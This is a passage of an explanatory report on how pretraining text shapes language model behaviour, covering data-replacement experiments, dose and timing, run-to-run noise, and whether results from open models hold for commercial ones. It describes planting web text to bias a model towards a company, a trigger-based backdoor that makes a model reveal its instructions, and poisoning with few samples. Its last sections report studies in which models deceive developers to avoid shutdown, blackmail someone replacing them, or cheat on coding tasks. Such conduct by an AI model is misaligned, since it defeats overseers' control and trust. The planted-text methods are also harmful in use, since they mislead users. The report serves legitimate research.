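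The effect of the scripted articles shrank when the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese. This may be because later training in the same language overwrites more of what the model learned from the articles. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies to a particular combination of articles and English post-training.

### Rewriting the data between two checkpoints

The experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues are a closer match for the definition of influence, because they changed text that the model had actually trained on. They used OLMo 2 models of two sizes, usually called 1B and 7B, and organised each experiment in three stages:

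1. **Select test questions.** Choose questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at a certain checkpoint, such as facts it has just learned.
2. **Match documents to them.** Search the text between that checkpoint and the previous one for documents that might have caused the behaviour.
3. **Change the documents and retrain.** Go back to the previous checkpoint, repeat the stretch with the changed text, and ask the questions again.

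Their first experiment tested the common explanation that models learn a fact from documents that mention both of its terms, such as Paris and France for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The word-counting studies described earlier fit this explanation, but popularity could also account for their results. The researchers chose facts that a model first got right at a certain checkpoint and kept getting right for thousands of steps. They replaced every document containing both terms in the stretch of training data leading up to that checkpoint with an unrelated one, usually of exactly the same length.

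Accuracy on those facts fell, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. Documents containing both terms therefore account for only part of how a model learns a fact. The model may have learned the rest from earlier text, or by connecting documents that each mention one of the terms.

In a more drastic version, the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either term. This suppressed the learning completely, but it meant replacing between 17 and 44 per cent of all documents, compared with 0.5 to 5 per cent in the first version. General damage to the model from replacing so much text is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy on facts the researchers had not targeted barely changed.

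They also did the reverse, moving documents with both terms from the next stretch into the current one. The model then learned the facts earlier, though not all of them. In another test, they replaced the matching documents with ones that expressed the same relation between other names, such as another country and its capital. The effect was similar to that of random replacements, so the specific pair of names mattered rather than the relation in general.

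Given these results, removing only the pages that contain both "Tarnbeck" and "reliable" might lower the company's score slightly but leave most of the site's influence in place. A researcher could easily mistake that small effect for evidence that the site as a whole has little influence.

### Pronouns and retrieved documents

The same three stages work for behaviour other than recall. Nadkarni and colleagues gave the models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They measured gender bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a profession's gender stereotype and sentences that contradict it.

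They then searched a stretch of training text for documents that mentioned the professions concerned and swapped the gender of the pronouns. The edits changed 4.5 to 12 per cent of documents but less than 1 per cent of tokens. Bias fell in both models, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions. Small edits can therefore change behaviour, at least when they all push in the same direction. Each experiment used only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences, and all the experiments were from early in training, so they do not show how much bias the edits would remove from a finished model.

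Many questions have no pair of names to search for, so for three sets of multiple-choice questions the researchers used two search engines to find the 1,000 most relevant documents per question and replaced those. One engine, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the question and answer. The other, DPR, converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds similar lists. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs, in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

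| Model | Questions | Original text | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 89.8 (0.8) | 76.0 (0.6) | 86.0 (2.8) |
| 1B | OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7 (2.0) | 70.2 (3.0) | 78.0 (2.0) |
| 1B | SciQ (science) | 89.8 (1.4) | 48.3 (2.3) | 59.4 (5.7) |
| 7B | MMLU | 84.8 (3.7) | 46.8 (2.1) | 57.1 (6.5) |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | 78.0 (4.9) | 65.3 (4.1) | 70.0 (1.6) |
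| 7B | SciQ | 80.6 (2.5) | 50.6 (2.4) | 55.0 (1.6) |

Accuracy fell in every case, and always further with the simpler keyword search. Even then it stayed well above the 25 to 28 per cent a model could get by always choosing the same option, partly because neither search engine finds exactly the right documents. When GPT-5 checked samples of the matched documents from all the experiments on facts, between 10 and 61 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the questions and the search method. A retraining experiment therefore tests the search method as well as the hypothesis, and a weak result may only mean that the search missed the documents that mattered.

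### Leaving out sites that block crawlers

Fan and colleagues removed text on a much larger scale and trained from scratch. They wanted to know how much a model loses if its developer respects sites' blocks on AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of educational web pages, and removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut 8 per cent of the tokens. For a third version of the corpus, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut about another 4 per cent.

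They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of each version. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, all three models averaged between 42.5 and 42.8 per cent. Removing the news sites did not lower scores even on questions about recent changes to Wikipedia or about political claims. The researchers think republished articles and other sources supplied the same facts.

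On another set of factual questions, the model trained without the blocked sites did noticeably worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting claims written to mislead it. The researchers suggest that scientific and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers removed all the blocked sites together, so the experiment cannot show which ones mattered.

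They also took a model trained without the blocked sites and continued its pretraining with some of the blocked text put back. One version continued for 10 billion tokens after the first 90 billion, and another for 100 billion after the first 1.6 trillion. Adding text from medical sites produced a noticeable gain. Continuing for 10 billion tokens takes a tenth of the compute of training for 100 billion from scratch, so researchers can test several groups of sites separately. But this design only estimates the effect of text added late in training.

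The experiment suggests that removing a website from the training data may not remove the facts it reported from what a model learns, because facts usually have many sources. This may not hold for opinions. If the Tarnbeck site is the only place that calls its pumps the best in the world, no other source will supply that claim. The tests measured only knowledge and reasoning, so they would not have revealed a change in how favourably the models describe a politician or a company.

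### Ten experiments in one run

Training from scratch costs less per experiment if one run includes several experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk did this in the 210-billion-token run described earlier, in which ten experiments together altered only 1.8 per cent of the data. In one, they replaced 0.09 per cent of the text with invented arithmetic puzzles, and the finished model was much better at such puzzles than the original. In another, they planted text that made the model reveal its instructions when a prompt contained a certain trigger.

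This works only if the experiments do not affect one another. If a researcher plants praise for Tarnbeck and for a rival pump maker in the same run, each may lower the other's score, and neither result would match that of a separate run. Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a test for such interactions that a researcher can carry out beforehand. They take a checkpoint and train it for a few steps with about 1 per cent of the data replaced by text from a single experiment, *j*. Then they measure the outcome of every experiment *i* and calculate

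**interaction(*i*, *j*) = outcome *i* after training on text *j* − outcome *i* after training on neither**

When *i* and *j* are the same, the result is the experiment's own effect. When they differ, it should be close to zero.

The researchers checked that the test can detect interactions by applying it to well-known benchmarks, which they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interactions among their own ten experiments, and training on the text of all ten together had much the same effects as training on each alone.

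The researchers acknowledge that the test does not suit their experiment on word-for-word memorisation. It also lasts only a few steps, so it could miss an interaction that builds up slowly over a full run. But two other results support the approach. Five of the experiments repeated earlier work by other researchers and reached the same conclusions. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the altered model scored 55.15 per cent and the original 55.51 per cent.

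The method suits small, unrelated changes. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or replace a large part of the corpus. A study of Tarnbeck could probably share a training run with one on medical advice, but not with one on tractor advertising.

### When identical runs differ

These experiments all compare one trained model with another, so run-to-run noise affects them all. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated a stretch of training from the same checkpoint, on the same text in the same order. They attribute this to the way training is spread over many graphics processors. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and these differences can grow over many updates.

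The effect on their results was large. They had chosen questions that the original model answered correctly at a certain checkpoint, so its accuracy on them was 100 per cent by design. Models retrained on unchanged text answered only 78 to 90 per cent of them correctly (the table's column for the original text). In the experiments on making models learn sooner, they chose questions that the original model got wrong, and models retrained on unchanged text answered 12 to 21 per cent of those correctly.

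Comparing a changed model only with the original can greatly overstate the effect of changing the data. With the BM25 documents replaced, the 7B model scored 65.3 per cent on OpenBookQA, almost 35 points below the original model's 100. But reruns on unchanged text averaged 78 per cent, so replacing the documents accounted for only 12.7 points. The researchers avoided this mistake by rerunning both versions three to five times.

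Most published intervals do not allow for variation between training runs. Waight and colleagues trained one model on each body of text and calculated their intervals over the 144 questions about China. For a rate of 80 per cent, such an interval runs from about 73 to 87 per cent. It covers uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not the chance that a second model trained on the same articles would have scored 70 per cent. The ten checkpoints do not capture this variation either, because they all come from a single run. The repetitions at rank 8 and on Llama 3.1 make it unlikely that chance alone produced the effect of scripted news, but they do not show how much the size of the effect varies between runs.

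Asking more questions does not solve the problem. Suppose a researcher trains three models with the Tarnbeck articles and three without, and puts 2,000 questions to each:

| Pair of models | With the articles | Without | Difference | 95% interval over questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.75 | 4.20 | 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| Second | 4.50 | 4.45 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Third | 4.55 | 4.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 |

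The intervals are narrow because there are so many questions (they are calculated assuming that the difference has a standard deviation of 1 across questions), and no two overlap. A researcher would confidently report a large effect after training only the first pair, but almost no effect after training only the second.

To allow for run-to-run noise, the researcher has to treat each trained model as one observation. With *k* models in each group and a standard deviation *s* between models trained the same way, the interval is

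**average difference ± *t* × *s* × √(2/*k*)**

Here *t* comes from Student's t-distribution with 2*k* − 2 degrees of freedom. It is large for small *k*, because a few models give only a rough idea of *s*. In the example, *s* is 0.13 and the average difference is 0.30. If the average and the spread stayed the same with other numbers of models, the intervals would be:

| Models in each group | *t* | 95% interval |
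|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be calculated | Unknown |
| 2 | 4.30 | −0.27 to 0.87 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 0.00 to 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0.11 to 0.49 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.18 to 0.42 |

With three models in each group, it is uncertain whether the articles have any effect, but with five, an effect is fairly clear. These intervals apply to the 2,000 questions used. With only 200, the researcher would also need to add the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

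The same calculation separates the stronger results of Nadkarni and colleagues from the weaker ones. For the 1B model on MMLU, replacing the BM25 documents lowered accuracy by 13.8 points, with an interval from about 12 to 15. Replacing the DPR documents lowered it by 3.8 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 8.5 points to a rise of 0.9, so three runs are too few to establish an effect. Five runs with the same average and spread would have narrowed the interval to a fall of 0.8 to 6.8 points.

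Fan and colleagues trained only one model on each version of their corpus, and one difference in their results is probably noise. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the model trained without the blocked sites scored 57.5 per cent and the one trained with them scored 52.2. It is hard to see why removing newspapers and medical sites would help with pronouns. Without that test, the model trained on all the sites would average 0.3 points higher than the other, instead of 0.3 points lower. The finding that general knowledge hardly changed is still reasonable, but a real loss of a point or so could easily have gone unnoticed.

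By the rule of thumb given earlier, each of the models in the Llama 2 experiment would take about seven hours on a processor that performs 100 trillion useful operations a second, so five repeats are realistic. Training a model from scratch five times is often impractical. A researcher who can do only one large run could invent companies in unrelated industries and use the lottery suggested earlier for pump parts to choose which ones get favourable articles. Both groups of companies would then be in the same model, so noise that raised or lowered every company's score equally would cancel out.

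## How much text it takes and when in training it counts

Waight and colleagues trained an open model on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news and nothing else, and it then gave more favourable answers about China. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. Whether they would still change the model's answers depends partly on the amount of such text, which researchers measure in several ways.

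### Documents, share and repetition

A researcher can count the documents that carry a claim, measure their share of all training tokens, or count how often the model is trained on the same claim, whether copied exactly or reworded. If all 5,000 documents on the Tarnbeck site call the pumps reliable, the model is trained on that claim 5,000 times, but if each document praises a different feature, it may be trained on each claim only once.

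The share shows how far a larger corpus dilutes the text:

**share = documents × tokens per document / tokens in the corpus**

At 1,000 tokens each, 6,400 articles contain 6.4 million tokens. In continued pretraining on those articles alone, their share is 1. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens it is 0.00000064, less than one millionth. Spread evenly, they would turn up once every 1.6 billion tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk updated their model's weights after every 2.1 million tokens, and at that rate only one update in about 740 would include an article. (The examples in the Llama 2 experiment had at most 512 tokens, so their share would be smaller still.)

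Despite the dilution, that experiment still shows that text of this kind pushes answers in a favourable direction, and that scripted news pushes them further than the same amount of other Chinese text. Neither the rate of almost 80 per cent nor the finding that 6,400 articles are enough applies to a commercial model. The answer that called China a democratic country also came after training on more text, 64,000 documents, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*.

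But commercial corpora probably contain far more than 6,400 documents with official Chinese wording. CulturaX alone had 3.1 million matches. If these documents average 1,000 tokens, they make up about one part in 2,000 of that corpus, a much larger share than a single company's website could reach.

### One passage, seen once

The smallest exposure is one document seen once. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured its effect by training 32 small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They trained four models from each of eight random seeds. In three of the four, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a row containing a 194-token passage. The fourth model kept the original row.

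One passage was about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964. Another described Gizmo Harrington, an invented Beatles pianist, and the third was random characters. Models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200.

Fifty steps later, the models trained on the Harrington passage had a lower loss on it than the models trained on the Nicol passage, by 0.039 nats per token. On the Nicol passage, the models trained on it had the lower loss, by 0.044 nats per token. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Lowering the loss by 0.04 nats per token makes each correct token *e*^0.04, or about 1.04, times as probable on average. Over 194 tokens, this makes the whole passage about 2,300 times as probable, though it remains extremely improbable.

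By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect either advantage.

| Passage | Advantage after 50 steps | Advantage at the end | Minimum detectable effect at the end | 95% interval at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo Harrington | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 | −0.009 to 0.028 |
| Jimmie Nicol | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.079 | −0.067 to 0.048 |

The intervals in the last column follow from the published effects and minimum detectable effects. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test has a good chance, usually 80 per cent, of finding significant. For *n* pairs of models whose differences have a standard deviation *s*,

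**minimum detectable effect ≈ (*t*₁ + *t*₂) × *s*/√*n***

Here *t*₁ is the threshold for significance and *t*₂ is the extra margin needed for 80 per cent power. With eight pairs, *t*₁ is 2.36 and *t*₂ is 0.90. For the Harrington passage, *s* is about 0.0215, which gives 3.26 × 0.0215/2.83, or 0.025.

The null result therefore does not prove that the passages left no effect. The Harrington advantage almost certainly shrank, because 0.039 lies outside the final interval, but a remaining advantage of 0.02 nats could easily have gone undetected. The evidence of decay is weaker for Nicol, whose final interval includes 0.044 and is therefore compatible with no decay.

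The result also applies to one small model and one insertion point, about 2 per cent of the way through training. Speck and Shepard did not test later insertion or repetition. They found that replacing a single row, even with random characters, altered the rest of training. The distance between the final weights and those of the untouched model was 44 per cent of the distance between models trained with different seeds. One group of models differed from its untouched counterparts by 0.052 nats on a passage it had never seen. A comparison with the untouched models would have mixed this drift with learning, so they compared the two prose passages with each other. A study of Tarnbeck needs control articles in the same positions for the same reason.

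### Repetition in a growing corpus

Repeated text leaves a clearer effect. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues inserted benchmark questions with their answers into training data between 4 and 144 times, then compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on questions they had left out. Bordt and Pawelczyk later repeated the experiment in their 210-billion-token run.

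| Study | Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Gain from 4 repetitions | Gain from 144 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 20 | 6 points | 54 points |
| Bordt and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 20 | 16 points | 43 points |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 1.5 billion | 140 | 1 point | 19 points |

The larger model in the first study gained less from 144 repetitions only because it started from a higher score; both models ended at about 95 per cent. The last two rows are more useful to compare because the models are nearly the same size but one trained on far more text. Other differences between the studies may account for some of the gap, but the same pattern appeared within the first study. When its smallest model trained on 15 times the usual amount of text, the effect of 12 repetitions was no longer distinguishable from zero.

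Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested dilution more directly in *Hubble*. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into two corpora, one of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion. They chose at random which texts to leave out and which to insert 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every task.

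For some behaviour, though, the number of documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of documents needed to implant a narrow behaviour barely grew with model size. How favourable a model is towards a pump maker may not follow this pattern, because the model also trains on plenty of other text about pumps.

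The choice between number and share greatly affects any estimate for a commercial model. In another of their experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk took four texts about invented subjects and had a language model reword each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a control program checked the probability that the model being trained assigned to the correct answers to questions about the texts. It inserted more rewordings into the training data if the probability was below target and fewer if it was above. The finished model answered 25 per cent of the questions correctly. This took 26 million tokens in total, with each text accounting for 6.5 million, or about 0.003 per cent of the corpus.

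If learning depends on the number of tokens, Tarnbeck's 5 million are almost enough to teach a model the facts in one text to that level. If it depends on their share of the corpus, a 10-trillion-token corpus would need about 310 million tokens, or 62 websites of Tarnbeck's size. Both figures are rough, because the program kept changing the dose and models may learn less from machine rewordings than from natural text.

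### Copies and rewordings

Rewordings are more likely than exact copies to survive deduplication, and they may also produce more usable knowledge. The Hubble researchers gave their 8-billion-parameter model only a person's name and asked for other details. It did better after training on many rewordings of the person's biography than after training on as many exact copies. However, training on reworded multiple-choice questions did not help the model answer the original questions.

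Even what a model learns from exact repetition can fail to carry over to a new format. Researchers trained the Hubble models on some pronoun questions in multiple-choice form, then tested the same questions as sentences with a gap. Accuracy fell as the number of repetitions in training rose. An amount of text that is enough for a model to pass a recall test may therefore not be enough to influence its advice.

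Text may also have little effect until its share of the training data passes a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with web text. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when the biographies made up 25 per cent or less of the tokens, and began to improve steadily only above 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, accuracy stayed near zero even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

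The researchers attribute this to competition for limited capacity. A small model reduces its loss more by learning general patterns of web text than by storing facts that rarely come up. The threshold fell as models grew, so these percentages do not apply to commercial models. A few claims repeated across a website also take up far less capacity than 320,000 biographies. Still, a small model used as a stand-in for a larger one may show no effect at a dose that would affect the larger model.

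Gu and colleagues also found that models learned more biographies when the researchers randomly discarded some of them and showed the rest more often. This suggests that a website's 5,000 articles would influence a model more if they repeated a few claims than if each made a different one.

### How models acquire and lose facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this process step by step by resuming the training of OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserting passages about invented subjects. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 steps apart. After each insertion, the probability the model gave to the correct facts jumped and then fell back. The model learned a repeated fact because each new gain came before the previous one had entirely disappeared.

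They called the fraction of the gain that remained after *t* steps the retainability, *R*. It followed

***R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁) ≈ −*a* log(*t*₂/*t*₁)**

so a model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The constant *a* is larger when forgetting is faster. For word-for-word recall in a 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, *a* was 0.25 after exact copies and 0.21 after rewordings. The advantage of rewordings was not universal. Late in pretraining, the model forgot conclusions that combined several sentences slightly faster after rewordings than after copies.

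Chang and colleagues infer that repeated exposures to a fact add up only if each comes before the gain from the last has vanished. If the interval is longer, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. They regard this limit as theoretical, and it varies with the training settings, becoming much shorter when they cut the batch size to a sixteenth. Tarnbeck's articles would appear once every 2 billion tokens in a 10-trillion-token corpus, but nobody outside the company could say whether that is often enough.

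How often a fact appears in the training data does not fully determine whether a model knows it at a given point in training. Gottesman and colleagues tested a model every 20,000 steps. Between checkpoints, it forgot 5.2 per cent of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8 per cent of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. It learned the highest percentage of facts in the last 20,000 steps.

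### Measuring memorisation across checkpoints

Retraining is not the only way to study timing. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied difference-in-differences to Pythia, a family of open models whose checkpoints and training order are public. Let *Y* be the average log-probability of a group of texts, *g* the step at which the model trains on them and *c* a later checkpoint. Then

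**memorisation = [*Y*(*c*) − *Y*(*g* − 1)] for the trained texts − [*Y*(*c*) − *Y*(*g* − 1)] for held-out texts**

The parallel-trends assumption is plausible here because the developers had shuffled the texts.

Researchers scored about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. Every group of training texts had some immediate effect, but for many the effect was undetectable by the end of the first pass through the data. The groups seen last had the strongest effects. Larger models retained more, and the pattern in a model with 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in one with 12 billion fairly well.

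This approach takes far less compute than retraining and applies to the actual model under study. But it measures only how well the model predicts the texts, not whether they change its other answers, and it requires checkpoints that companies do not release. The later Hubble project randomised its insertions instead of relying on the accidental order of the data.

### Early and late exposure

The Hubble suite also includes six models with 1 billion parameters, trained with the same texts inserted at different points in training. Texts inserted only in the first quarter were not measurably memorised by the finished model. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were memorised more than the same texts spread throughout training. In the run by Bordt and Pawelczyk, Gaussian watermarks that appeared later in training were likewise easier to detect.

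The effect of training text can fade quickly. Bordt and colleagues resumed training OLMo-7B from an intermediate checkpoint and inserted benchmark questions four times. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87 per cent of that gain was gone after 13 per cent of the remaining training. In a small model, even the effect of 144 repetitions disappeared after enough further training. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated that test in a larger model, a small effect persisted, so heavy repetition may have a lasting influence.

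Part of the reason lies in how training software updates the weights. At step *i*, the learning rate *ηᵢ* sets the size of the update, and a setting called weight decay, *λ*, shrinks all the weights slightly. The contribution of that step's update to the final weights is therefore proportional to

***cᵢ* = *ηᵢλ* × (1 − *ηᵢ₊₁λ*) × (1 − *ηᵢ₊₂λ*) × … × (1 − *η_Tλ*)**

where *T* is the last step. If *ηλ* stays at 0.00003, an update made 100,000 steps before the end keeps only about 5 per cent of its original size. From published settings, Bordt and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the data it saw at the start of training.

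Earlier text can have more effect than the very last text, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured a finished model's loss on each batch of its training data, in the order it had seen them. The loss was often lowest on batches from late in training but before the end.

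They then trained ten models for each of three learning-rate schedules, placing the same code-rich text in a different tenth of training each time. Under all three schedules, the models predicted new code-rich text best when that text had been placed where the curve was lowest. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70 per cent of training, the best place was before the drop.

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether text has more effect when it is concentrated near the end of training or spread throughout. Concentrating it near the end had more effect in the Hubble experiment, but Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions repeated throughout training. Different learning-rate schedules may explain the conflict. Companies rarely disclose their schedules, so an outsider cannot tell which part of a closed model's training counted most. The date Tarnbeck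 published an article would not help much either, because developers shuffle pretraining text and an old article can appear in the final steps.

### Designing a dose series

A single dose cannot reveal a threshold or show whether an effect is still growing. A dose series needs a zero level and preferably at least four others, spaced by a constant factor. Suppose a researcher trains open models on 100 billion tokens and keeps the number of articles about pumps the same in each:

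| Tarnbeck articles | Neutral pump articles | Tarnbeck tokens per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 | 4,960 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 4,800 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 50 |

The whole site would supply 0.5 of every million tokens in a 10-trillion-token corpus. The 40-article level is close to that share, and the 5,000-article level matches the actual number of articles. If the effect appears only at 5,000, the researcher needs to know whether it depends on the number of articles or on their share of the corpus. Training another model on 500 billion tokens with 5,000 articles would help separate the two, because the articles' share would be 10 per million, the same as for 1,000 articles in the smaller corpus. If share matters, the effect should resemble that of the 1,000-article level.

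To study timing, the researcher would take one of the higher levels and insert all its articles in the second tenth of training, all in the last tenth, or evenly throughout. The zero-level models should receive neutral articles at the same points. The main measurement should come after all training, including post-training, because the public uses the finished model. A checkpoint saved soon after the early insertion is also worth testing. If the effect is present there but absent at the end, the model learned from the articles and later lost the effect. If it is absent at both points, there may have been too few articles to produce it.

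A cheaper design extends the lottery of invented companies to five dose levels, including zero, by randomly assigning 30 of 150 companies to each level in a single run. With 5,000 favourable or neutral articles per company, the inserted text would be less than 1 per cent of the corpus. If the scores of companies at the same level have a standard deviation of 0.4, the minimum detectable effect between any level and zero is 2.85 × 0.4 × √(2/30), or about 0.29 points on the seven-point scale. The researcher should report this figure alongside the results, because a flat line across the doses would not rule out an effect of 0.2 points.

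## Whether results from open models hold for commercial ones

A dose series would show how many Tarnbeck articles it takes to change an open model's answers, but most farmers who ask a chatbot about pumps use a commercial one. The open model is only a proxy for the commercial model, and the two differ in at least six ways. Each difference could make the articles' effect larger or smaller in the open model than in the commercial one.

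| Difference | Why the effect may be larger in the proxy | Why it may be smaller in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A small model knows less about pumps from other text | A small model may learn the articles without applying them to new questions |
| Corpus | A smaller corpus has fewer independent reviews | It also has fewer copies of Tarnbeck's claims on other sites |
| Share of the text | Researchers usually add the text in concentrated form | They may add fewer documents than a company collected |
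| Post-training | A few thousand examples overwrite little | A company's examples may favour the kind of answer the articles encourage |
| Reasoning | The proxy answers at once, without comparing alternatives | A model that reasons at length has more chances to recall the articles |
| Evaluation format | Researchers' questions often resemble the added text | Questions with two options can miss a change of tone |

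The differences can bias a proxy's result in either direction, so no standard correction turns it into an estimate for the target. One question researchers have tested at both scales is whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave.

### Misbehaving AI in an open model

The web has plenty of text about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, from science fiction to safety research. A model trained on it might learn to expect such behaviour from an AI, and then behave that way itself when told that it is one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They varied only the text about AI:

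- **Unfiltered:** the ordinary corpus.
- **Filtered:** the corpus without documents that a blocklist flagged for discussing AI or sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents.
- **Negative text:** the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, at about 1 per cent of tokens.
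- **Positive text:** the ordinary corpus plus the same amount about AI systems that behave well.

A run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which the researchers price at roughly $35,000, so they trained each version only once.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers intend, such as deceiving them to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. For each question based on an article or podcast, other models wrote about 2,800 negative and 2,800 positive documents in which an AI faces a similar situation. These models wrote no documents for the textbook questions, which the researchers held out to test whether the effects would generalise.

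The researchers also trained versions that received the synthetic text only in mid-training, or only in a short stage of continued pretraining after that. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before and after the same post-training.

| Text about AI | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
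| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Negative, throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Negative, mid-training only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Negative, continued pretraining only | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
| Positive, throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Positive, mid-training only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| Positive, continued pretraining only | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

Positive text made a large difference, including on the held-out questions. The article questions are an easy test, because the researchers generated the documents from them. The textbook questions are a fairer test, but the same model wrote both sets, in the same format and about the same kinds of danger.

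The evidence that negative text does harm is weaker. Versions that received it throughout pretraining made the misaligned choice 51 per cent of the time, about the same as the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and it had no effect on their answers to the textbook questions. Only the versions that received it late chose the misaligned action clearly more often than chance.

The unfiltered model's 45 per cent is also fairly close to guessing, and small models often pick an option because of its position. The researchers asked every question in both orders, which stops position from favouring either action but pulls the result towards 50 per cent:

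**measured rate = *b* × 50% + (1 − *b*) × *r***

Here *b* is the share of answers that depend only on the position of the options, and *r* is the share of the remaining answers that are misaligned. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias. If it picked the first option 60 per cent of the time, *b* would be 0.2 and *r* about 43 per cent, so that bias would explain little of the 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. A better objection is that the blocklist removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as negative writing, so the gap reflects the effect of all three.

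The published error bars cover only eight variations in the wording and order of the options. They don't include variation between training runs, so the six-point rise from negative text could be due to chance. The late versions allow a cleaner comparison because they started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the unfiltered model.

Post-training reversed the result for the model that had received negative text throughout, which now made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model (27 per cent against 35). Anyone who had tested it only before post-training would have got the direction of the effect wrong for the finished assistant. The late versions still made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They may be right, but the model that received negative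 text throughout had already become much less misaligned early in mid-training, while it was still receiving negative documents, and they have no clear explanation for that.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on 230,000 of the negative ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training, which combined worked examples with reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics, coding and other problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not interfere with the documents' effect.

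They ran three kinds of test:

- **The questions from the original study.** The three models came out in the expected order, with the positive documents best and the negative ones worst. The differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and all three models made far fewer misaligned choices. The differences shrank further on the textbook questions.
- **Seven chat tests.** One used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to provoke deception. Another gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. Only two of the seven clearly separated the positive model from the negative one. The positive model did better on blackmail, but the negative model did better on a test of concern for human well-being.
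- **Agent tests.** These measured whether a model working on a task would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

On every chat test, both copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the third copy, which wasn't. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment may have made the subject more salient, whichever way the stories ended. But the experiment can't show whether the subject mattered, because the third copy also had less training and no copy was trained on as many documents about another subject.

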